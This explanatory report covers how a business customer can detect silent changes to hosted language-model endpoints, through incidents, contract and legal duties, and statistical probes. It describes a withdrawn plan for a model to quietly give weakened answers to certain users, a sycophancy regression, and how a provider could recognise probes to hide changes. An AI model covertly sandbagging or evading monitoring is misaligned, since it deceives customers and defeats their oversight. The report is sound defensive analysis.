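Suppose the claims assistant starts approving more broken-suitcase claims in June, and the insurer finds nothing new in its documents, case notes or tool descriptions. The provider has probably changed something behind its endpoint. Such changes usually have routine causes. Ristea and Mavroudis list maintenance, safety improvements, capacity management and gradual rollouts, none of which involves deception. Providers announce some of these changes but not others, and the law requires them to tell customers less than an insurer might expect.

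### What a dated snapshot is meant to prevent

A provider can retrain a model and serve the new weights under the old name. Without changing the weights, it can also edit its own system prompt, adjust a safety filter, or send some requests to a different model. It can also quantise the model, which means storing each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, so the quantised copy is cheaper to run, though its answers may be worse. Some changes are accidental, such as those caused by a faulty server setting. When a provider retires a model, it may redirect requests for the old name to a newer model instead of refusing them.

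A dated snapshot is mainly a promise about the weights, so it covers only some of these causes.

| Cause | Example | Is a snapshot meant to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under an old name | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | Yes |
| Edited system prompt | Grok on X, May 2025 | Only if the provider's promise covers its own prompts |
| Changed safety filter | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | No |
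| Compression | No confirmed case among these incidents | Yes, if the provider counts a compressed copy as a different version |
| Routing to another model | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | No |
| Infrastructure fault | Three Claude models or more, August–September 2025 | No |
| Retirement with redirection | Some Gemini models, announced December 2026 | Only until the retirement date |

It is unclear whether compressing a model counts as changing it, because the compressed copy comes from the same training run and a provider could argue that it is the same model. Customers often suspect providers of serving a cheaper copy at busy times. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* states that the company never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but an insurer has to rely on the company's word for this.

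### A change in behaviour or a loss of ability?

Customers have been arguing about silent changes since at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The first draft of their paper reported that the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that switched from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" would get the same scores without losing any ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added numbers that were not prime and still found that accuracy fell, from 84% to 51%.

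The objection is stronger against their programming test, because the lower score didn't show that GPT-4 had lost its ability to program. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. These marks make code easier to read in a chat window, but a computer can't run the answer if they're left in.

This distinction matters less to the insurer than to a researcher who wants to know whether models are getting worse, because either kind of change can stop the insurer's code from working. OpenAI offered both versions in the 2023 study as dated snapshots, so customers who had pinned the March version kept it when the undated name switched to a newer one.

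### Three incidents from 2025

OpenAI's excessively agreeable GPT-4o update passed most of the company's checks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update.

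The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT had run the new weights, the new weights with a new prompt, and the old weights, all under one name. OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates to models in ChatGPT, but it didn't mention the API.

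At xAI, someone changed only the prompt. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports the company's statement that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025 directed its Grok bot on X to give a particular answer on a political topic. For a few hours, the bot brought up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. Users noticed at once because the answers were bizarre, but an edit that made the claims assistant slightly more generous might go unnoticed for months.

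xAI explained itself the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes it as saying that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt edit for an incident in February, and that it has since posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Publication lets outsiders read the prompts, though they can't confirm that the running system uses the same text.

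Anthropic's three bugs took much longer to find. On 5 August 2025, one of them began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how the company spread traffic increased that share on 29 August, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so if a customer's first request went to the wrong server, its follow-up requests probably did too. One insurer could have had poor answers for days while another saw nothing unusual.

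The second bug, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code. The third had been hidden by a workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024, after finding that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August, its engineers fixed what they thought was the underlying fault and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate bug in the compiler. That bug's behaviour could change depending on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

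Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't investigate until late August. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. On 12 September, Anthropic told customers in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. It published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug appeared.

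Pinning the model name would not have helped, because the weights never changed. Buying the same model through an outside platform might have helped, because misrouting on Amazon Bedrock peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests and the other two bugs did not affect outside platforms.

### Cases from 2026

The next spring, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three overlapping changes in the software around the model. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming agent, and announced this in the product. It reversed the change on 7 April because users preferred better answers to faster ones. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so the agent lost the record of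 why it had taken earlier steps. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, then removed it four days later after a broader evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance.

The changes did not affect the API, but they did reach Anthropic's Agent SDK, a package that other companies use to build agents. If the insurer's orchestration library relied on that package, its assistant could have got worse while the model, the endpoint and the insurer's prompt stayed the same. The insurer has more control over the package than over the provider's servers, because it can pin the package's version and set the amount of reasoning explicitly.

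OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that automated monitors reroute traffic they flag as a high cybersecurity risk from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. In *Ask HN*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, a user who suspected silent rerouting posted a response from 12 February whose model field listed a GPT-5.2 snapshot. This met the definition of model substitution, but OpenAI had documented the practice and the other model's name appeared in the response. The insurer's code can easily compare the model name it requested with the one it received. This check detects rerouting when the provider reports it honestly, but not when a gateway rewrites the field.

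Status notices can be too vague to act on. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected API components and said the company was investigating "a potential issue". Degraded performance could mean slower answers or worse ones. An insurer that uses the model to issue automatic refunds can tolerate slow answers for an afternoon, but it should pause the refunds if the answers may be wrong.

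### Secrecy against attackers, notice for customers

Some changes need to be quick. If a provider learns that a certain phrase in an uploaded document makes its model ignore instructions, it may be able to block the phrase within hours. Announcing the change in advance would tell attackers that a weakness exists and how long they have to use it.

Anthropic made a broader argument for secrecy when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, Anthropic's document describing the model's tests and safeguards. Fable would give less effective answers to requests aimed at developing competing frontier models, without telling the user. Anthropic planned to do this by changing prompts, steering the model's internal activity or adding small sets of trained weights. It estimated that this would affect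 about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within two days. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Anthropic had chosen an invisible one because it could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the API now blocks such a request and returns a category of refusal. Customers can also choose to have another model answer instead, and the response then records the switch.

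A hidden safeguard does the most harm to customers it flags by mistake, though Anthropic's argument about probing is reasonable. These customers may use a deliberately weakened answer, whereas an error would let them appeal or rephrase the request. For the claims assistant, an outright refusal is much safer than a weakened answer because the insurer's code can pass the claim to an employee.

Secrecy about a security fix also loses most of its value once the fix is running. An attacker who already knows the phrase will find out on the next attempt that it no longer works, so silence mainly keeps the information from customers. A provider may still have reason to wait a little, because the first fix may be incomplete or other providers' models may have the same weakness. Software companies often handle this by releasing a fix first and publishing the details later. A model provider could likewise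 announce, a few days after the fix, that it had changed a filter affecting uploaded documents. This would give attackers little help, and the insurer would know to rerun its tests with hostile invoices and check that honest ones still get through.

A more practical objection is that large providers change something almost every day, and customers would not read daily notices. A well-documented version number for the whole serving configuration would be better, but OpenAI's fingerprint field never became one.

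### What the providers' terms promise

The main providers do commit to notice before they retire a model.

| Service | Notice before retirement | Later requests for the old name |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | Fail |
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days | Fail with a "not found" error |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | At least 60 days for generally available models | Fail |
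| Google Cloud | Retirement dates in a public list | Usually fail with a "not found" error |
| Google's Gemini API | Announcements in its release notes | Automatic routing for some models |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets the longest notice periods, with an exception for safety or compliance concerns that require faster action. Microsoft also commits at launch not to retire a generally available model for at least 365 days. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists notice on 30 September 2026 and retirement on 30 November. In those 61 days, a customer had to choose a replacement, adjust its prompts and repeat its security tests. The insurer can do this if it has testers available and permission already in place to test the new model.

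These terms can change too. An older version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice. A model's retirement date may differ between platforms, because Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own dates. Anthropic emails retirement notices to customers who are actively using the model. If the gateway's operator holds the account, the operator gets the email and the insurer has to rely on the operator to forward it.

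Google describes its cloud platform as returning an error after a model is retired, which is inconvenient but obvious. For the separate Gemini API, Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records a notice of 1 December 2026 about deprecations and automatic routing for Argon and Gemini 2.5 models. The routing may let existing integrations continue working, but an insurer that missed the notice could find its assistant running on a model it had never tested. Azure has also offered a setting that upgrades a deployment automatically, which the insurer should switch off for refund decisions.

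A notice period doesn't help if a government intervenes. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that it had to disable both models abruptly for every customer. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The insurer therefore needs a tested backup model, preferably from another provider, or enough employees to handle claims for three weeks.

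These periods apply only to retirement. They don't require a provider to tell customers before it changes a filter, a routing rule or the serving software behind a model that is still available. For those changes, the insurer has to rely on release notes, any terms it can negotiate, and the law.

### What the law lets a customer demand

| Law | In force | Who gets the information | Does a minor model change trigger a duty? |
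|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Companies that build on the model; regulators; the public, for a summary of training content | Only if the change makes the documentation out of date |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Since 17 January 2025 | The financial firm, through its contract | Only if the contract covers it |
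| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | The public and state authorities | No, unless it amounts to a substantial modification |

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare documentation, keep it up to date, and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. That includes the insurer, which puts the claims assistant into service under its own name. The documentation must give the insurer a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The insurer could use this information to fill some of the gaps in its bill of materials, although the provider may withhold trade secrets.

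Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 89, the insurer can complain to the Commission's AI Office if the provider doesn't supply the documentation.

The EU AI Act requires providers to keep their documentation current, which is a weaker duty than warning customers about changes. Annex XII, which lists what the documentation must cover, does not specifically mention safety filters or a provider's hidden prompts, so a provider could probably change either without altering anything on the list. If an update significantly changed what the model can do, the general requirement would oblige the provider to revise the documentation, but the Act sets no deadline for this and doesn't require the provider to email customers.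 Ordinary retraining doesn't count as a new model either, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It is more useful to the insurer because it sets a deadline for answering customers' requests. Providers that sign its transparency chapter agree to respond within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, if the customer needs the information to understand the model for its own system or to meet its own duties under the Act. They also agree to keep superseded documentation for ten years. But the insurer still has to make the request, which it can't do for a change it hasn't noticed.

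These rules do little to identify a hosted model. The Code's documentation form calls for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash for a downloadable model or the endpoint's web address for a hosted one. That address can stay the same through every kind of change in the first table.

The Code's safety chapter requires a report to the AI Office for the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk. The provider must update the report if a change materially undermines the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. The public gets a summary at most. These risks are large-scale, such as help with biological weapons, so a new tendency to accept repair invoices as genuine wouldn't require an update.

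SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The report must include the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

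The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to disclose. The insurer can read those criteria to see which updates the provider intends to disclose. The law explicitly requires a justification when a large developer materially changes its safety framework, not when it changes a model, so Ristea and Mavroudis slightly overstate the law when they say developers must disclose and justify any substantial modification. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. The insurer, wherever it is based, has no claim of its own under this law.

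DORA gives the insurer the most leverage, although it does so by placing duties on the insurer. It applies to EU financial firms, including all but the smallest insurers, and defines ICT services broadly enough that a third-party model API almost certainly qualifies. Article 30 requires every contract between a firm and a technology supplier to describe the service levels, including how the parties update them. The contract must also commit the supplier to notifying the firm before it moves its service or the data to another region or country.

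The requirements are stricter if the service supports a "critical or important function", one whose failure would materially harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with its licence. An assistant that decides most of the insurer's claims would probably qualify, while one that handles a few small refunds may not. If the service qualifies, the contract must set precise performance targets, give the insurer rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and require the supplier to report any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels.

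That reporting duty depends on what the service levels measure. If they cover only uptime and response time, an update that makes the model easier to trick doesn't breach them, and the provider has nothing to report. Anthropic's misrouted requests still returned answers, so they would have counted as successes under a contract based on uptime. The insurer could instead agree targets for the model's behaviour, such as a minimum score on a fixed set of claims and a maximum number of improper payments on 300 hostile invoices. The provider would then have to report any change that threatened either figure. The provider shouldn't see all the test cases, or it could tune the model to pass them.

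The insurer could also ask for 30 days' notice of planned changes to weights, filters or routing, and notice within three days after an emergency security fix. If it buys access through a gateway, it needs the gateway's operator to obtain the same terms from the provider and pass the notices on. A large provider may well refuse to amend its standard contract for a mid-sized insurer. But the insurer can't waive DORA's requirements, so if the provider won't accept the mandatory terms, the insurer must find another provider or keep the assistant out of critical work.

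## How can a customer detect that an endpoint has changed?

The insurer can check for changes itself, whatever notice its contract promises, by sending the endpoint the same requests at regular intervals and comparing the answers. Two recent methods do this with one-token answers and cost between a few cents and a few dollars a year. They detect very small changes on endpoints that support them, but one or both don't work on several of the newest models. The insurer also can't tell from an alarm what changed or whether the change matters.

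### Comparing samples from two dates

An unchanged model can give different answers to identical requests, so the insurer has to compare how often each answer occurs. Let P be the probability distribution of answers to a fixed set of prompts in March, and let Q be the distribution in April. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, and the alternative is that P ≠ Q. The insurer has only samples from P and Q, so this is a two-sample test. New weights, a hidden prompt or different hardware all count as changes if they alter the answers to the chosen prompts.

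A customer can test an endpoint with benchmark questions that have known answers, but asking enough of them is expensive. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Benchmarks also miss small changes, because marking an answer right or wrong discards most of the information in it. For example, if the probability of a correct answer falls from 95% to 90%, the model will usually still get the question right.

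Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give a formula for how many questions a benchmark needs. Suppose both versions answer the same N questions, accuracy falls by δ, and the two versions' scores differ on a share p of the questions. A test for a fall in accuracy with a 5% false-alarm rate then has a power of about

1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(N/p)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If scores differ on 10% of questions and accuracy falls by one percentage point, 200 questions give a power of only about 12%. The insurer would need about 6,200 questions to raise it to 80%.

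### One letter in, one token out

Log probabilities reveal much more per request than the output text does. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the customer sends the letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The values fluctuate between identical requests, so the customer repeats the request and compares averages.

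Suppose the insurer has ten responses from each date, and m different tokens appear in them. If a token is missing from a response's list, the insurer gives it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. Let āᵢ be token i's average log probability in March and b̄ᵢ its average in April. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference:

S = (1/m) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

If there are two tokens, with averages of −0.50 and −1.20 in March and −0.56 and −1.10 in April, then S = (0.06 + 0.10)/2 = 0.08. To check whether 0.08 is unusual, the insurer runs a permutation test. It mixes the 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates S, repeating the whole process perhaps 1,000 times. If nothing changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and the random splits should often give values of at least 0.08. If only three of the 1,000 splits do, the p-value is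 0.003, and the insurer has good evidence of a change.

A customer can detect a change with a single-letter prompt such as "x" because further training or compression typically alters all the model's weights, which slightly shifts its answers even to unrelated prompts. Prompts of about 33 tokens performed only about 1% better than "x".

The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made these versions by fine-tuning the models, removing some of their weights or adding random noise. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that an altered model gives a larger test statistic than an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5. Model equality testing compares the wording of longer answers.

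| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's price |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are for a customer who sends each prompt once an hour. A test needs ten responses after the change, so an alarm based on a full set would come about ten hours later.

Log probability tracking was clearly better than model equality testing, but its lead over the algebra questions was within the margin of error. It was much better than both, however, at detecting small changes. At an AUC of 0.9, it could detect the removal of one weight in 1,024, compared with about one in 16 for the algebra questions and one in two for model equality testing. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and changes the model far less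 than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24, and flagged a change only when the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average at that endpoint.

They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download a fixed copy. Most of the endpoints probably served open-weight models, but that doesn't fully explain why these models accounted for so many of the changes. OpenAI, Azure and xAI together had about 0.3 suspected changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 1.1 for the other seven providers, which mainly host open models.

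None of the 37 detected changes was at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Over 6.9 endpoint-years of observation, that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, and the strict rule would have missed small changes. One of these endpoints was the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, whose fingerprint field rotated constantly in the later study by Ristea and Mavroudis. Many of those fingerprints may therefore have reflected infrastructure differences that hardly affected the answers.

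Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without a list of real changes, the study can't measure its false-alarm rate or how many changes it missed. But its charts show sudden, lasting shifts that ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to explain.

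The method's main practical limit is that most endpoints don't return log probabilities. The researchers got them from 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded (23%). A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that the API doesn't support log probabilities for reasoning models, although the same user got some from GPT-5.1.

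### Prompts with two equally likely answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes border-input tracking, or B3IT, which needs only the endpoint's answers. The method looks for border inputs, which are prompts on which two or more tokens tie for the most likely first token.

A small calculation explains why ties are useful. Before choosing a token, the model gives each one a score. Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance, and d is the first one's score minus the second's. At temperature τ, the model picks the first with probability

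p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ)).

If the scores tie, d = 0 and p is one half at every temperature. Suppose an update raises d to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p becomes 0.5025, and the insurer would need many thousands of samples to notice the change. At a temperature of 0.001, p becomes 0.99995, so an endpoint that used to return each answer half the time now almost always returns the same one.

If the first token was already ahead by a full point, the model chooses it practically every time at a temperature of 0.001, before and after the update. An ordinary prompt is therefore useless for detecting the update at the low temperature that makes a tied prompt extremely sensitive to it.

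More generally, let d′ be the rate at which an update changes d. The probability p then changes at the rate p(1 − p)d′/τ, while a single answer has variance p(1 − p). Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives the squared signal-to-noise ratio for one sample:

SNR² = p(1 − p)(d′)² / τ²

When two tokens tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as τ approaches zero. If one token leads by a gap g, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like e^(−g/τ), which falls faster than 1/τ² rises, so the ratio approaches zero. The paper proves that the ratio also grows without limit when more than two tokens tie, unless the update moves all the tied scores by the same amount. A random change to the weights would almost never do that.

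Exact ties between real numbers should almost never occur, but they are common in practice. The researchers attribute this to rounding and to small variations between identical requests. To find ties, the customer sends thousands of one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer as border inputs. It then samples each border input 50 times as a reference and takes three new samples of each whenever it runs a test.

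### How often three samples mislead

Suppose a border input has two tied tokens, A and B, and the insurer sees both in its 50 reference samples. The simplest rule is to report a change if either token is missing from the new samples. If nothing has changed, three new samples are all A with probability 1/8 and all B with probability 1/8, so the rule gives a false alarm with probability 1/4.

The paper's general bounds give the same figure. With k tied tokens, n₁ reference samples and n₂ new ones, the false-alarm probability is at most

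k(1 − 1/k)^(n₁) + k(1 − 1/k)^(n₂).

For k = 2, n₁ = 50 and n₂ = 3, the first term is negligible and the second is 1/4. If the model has changed so that it always answers A, the rule misses the change only if all 50 reference samples were also A, which has probability 2⁻⁵⁰.

One prompt is therefore good at catching changes but raises far too many false alarms. With five prompts, the insurer can raise an alarm only when the three samples agree on all five, which happens by chance with probability (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. But a change that affects only three of the five ties may go unnoticed that day. More samples would reduce both kinds of error, but no test can eliminate them. With n samples from each date on a single two-token prompt, the false-alarm and miss probabilities always add up to at least 2^−(n+1).

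In tests on altered versions of nine open models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 for detecting the changes, using five prompts and three samples per prompt. Running it hourly costs $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the next best method that, like B3IT, uses only the model's answers had an AUC of 0.61.

### Twenty-three days of monitoring

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found changes at eight. They measured the difference between new and reference samples on a scale from 0 to 1, where a tie that collapses to a single token scores 0.5. They counted a change only when the average difference stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. This rule excluded brief disturbances, but also any change in the first or last few days of the study.

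A public record confirms one of the eight. Together AI (2026), which hosts other developers' models, noted in its changelog on 29 January that it was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with about twice as many parameters. It called this a same-lineage upgrade "with compatible behavior". Together AI's *Deprecations* policy requires only three days' notice for such a redirect, and customers can keep the old version by paying for a dedicated endpoint. Less than a month later, Together AI removed the replacement model as well.

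Chauvin describes the redirect in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* as silent, "though with a public announcement". A customer that missed the changelog would still have seen its requests succeed under the old name. Two other detected changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. The researchers suspect a similar swap because Together AI had redirected that model on 23 January, but neither host has confirmed it.

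### 438 false alarms a year

An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it will produce on average 0.05 × 8,760 = 438 false alarms a year for an endpoint that never changes, or more than one a day. The insurer's staff would soon stop investigating them.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. To average one false alarm a year, an hourly test must have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 8,760, or about 0.011%. A permutation test on ten responses from each date can reach this rate, because there are 184,756 ways to split 20 responses into two groups of ten. With three responses from each date, there are only 20 ways, and the p-value can never fall below 10%. If the insurer ran the five-prompt border-input rule hourly, it would get about nine false alarms a year. Running it daily would reduce that to about one every three years.

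Strict thresholds make the test slower to detect small changes. They also apply to each test separately, so ten consecutive results that all look slightly odd may not trigger an alarm, even though together they are strong evidence of a change. Rerunning an ordinary test as data accumulates produces more false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applied a 5% test to a rolling window each time a new score arrived, which it describes as standard industry practice. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

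Sequential tests limit false alarms by keeping a running score called an e-process. The score starts at 1, and if nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the customer decides to stop. The customer raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α (*Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, 2026). If the endpoint hasn't changed, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts.

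The score works like a gambler's money. The insurer starts with €1 and bets that the three samples on a border input will agree. If they do, it multiplies its money by 2.5, and if they don't, it keeps half. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the samples agree with probability ¼, so the bet is fair (¼ × 2.5 + ¾ × 0.5 = 1) and the chance of ever reaching €1,000 is at most one in 1,000. If an update makes the endpoint always return a single token for each of the five prompts, the insurer's money grows by a factor of 2.5⁵, or about 98, with each daily test and passes €1,000 on the second day.

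The payouts have to match the real odds. If a prompt's two answers occur 70% and 30% of the time, three samples all agree 37% of the time, and the same bet would make money even if the endpoint had not changed. The insurer should therefore set the payouts from its reference samples.

A long period without a change also delays detection of the next one, because the insurer gradually loses nearly all its money and then needs a long time to win it back. It can fix this by topping its money up to €1 before any test it would otherwise start with less. The method then guarantees an average of at least 1,000 tests between false alarms, instead of a small chance of ever having one. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) places such methods in the older field of change-point detection, where reducing false alarms always means detecting real changes later.

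*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes a monitoring system that combines evidence from successive tests. The system detected a new model version, an 8-bit copy and a different inference engine at the first test after each change, but needed 18 tests to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

### Endpoints and changes that escape the probes

Border-input tracking depends on a near-zero temperature and a visible first token. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints, but the method failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the customer never received the first token the model produced.

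Newer models are even harder to test. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature other than the default, according to LiteLLM, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* says the model's thinking is always on. OpenAI's *Model guidance* says customers can't switch off reasoning on GPT-6.1 Sol, though they can on GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenRouter warns that its gateway accepts a temperature setting for Claude 5 Sonnet but silently ignores it. An insurer that didn't know this would find many prompts with varying answers, but the cause would be ordinary random variation, not sensitive ties.

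A minimum output length is less of an obstacle. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter. This requirement would raise the yearly cost of log probability tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70.

If a model supports neither method, the insurer can compare whole answers. The system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* sends 800 short requests per test, converts each answer into a list of numbers, and checks whether the lists differ more between dates than within one date. It doesn't need log probabilities or a low temperature, but with a reasoning model, the insurer would also pay for the reasoning on all 800 requests.

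The insurer could instead apply the idea behind border inputs by writing 20 test claims that the assistant approves about half the time. The factor p(1 − p) in the formula above is largest at one half, so these claims reveal small changes better than claims the assistant almost always approves or rejects. They also test the whole assistant, including its system prompt and tools. Running each claim 20 times a week would be much more expensive than sending a one-letter prompt, but a shift in the approval rate would directly affect how much the insurer pays out.

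A provider or gateway that wanted to hide a change could recognise the probes and keep answering them from the old configuration or from saved results. A customer that sends "x" every hour is easy to spot. Border inputs are harder to recognise because each customer can find its own, but thousands of one-token prompts from one account still look unusual. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider caught hiding a change this way would suffer more than one caught making an unannounced update. This may deter a large company, but probably not an anonymous reseller.

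Probes can also miss changes that the provider isn't trying to hide. A safety classifier that reacts only to suspicious documents would probably ignore the letter "x", so a new version could change how the assistant handles repair invoices without affecting the probe. A change that only shortens long answers may not affect the first token either. Faults that affect few requests can also go undetected. When Anthropic's routing bug sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, 24 independent hourly probes would have had about an 82% chance of all reaching the right ones.

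Chauvin reports that many providers' endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at temperatures just above it, and he can't explain why. A probe at zero might therefore test software that the insurer's normal requests don't use.

### A real change may be harmless

In December 2025, an alarm from the system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* prompted the host, Parasail, to confirm that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm correctly detected a change, but nothing suggests that the model became worse. In another case, log probability tracking flagged a model at Chutes whose returned tokens had changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens.

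Some endpoints vary too much for a customer to identify a single change. When the same system monitored the model Kimi K2 in November 2025, nearly every test of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm, while tests of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none. DeepInfra may have been spreading requests across different kinds of machines. An insurer that used such an endpoint would need a reference sample covering several days, or a different host.

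The size of the statistic isn't a good guide to harm either. A new hidden prompt can change a model's wording enough to trigger a text-based test without changing which tools the model chooses. *AgentProv* (2026) found signs of this on OpenRouter endpoints. An update could also barely change the answer to "x" but make the model more likely to accept a false invoice as genuine. The probe is useful for deciding when to run the more expensive tests needed to measure harm.

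### From alarm to decision

If the insurer's daily probe raises an alarm, engineers first check whether a change on the insurer's side caused it. They check the probe's code and settings, the software library that sends it, and the account, region and gateway it uses. The probe contains no policy documents or case notes, so a change to those can't be responsible.

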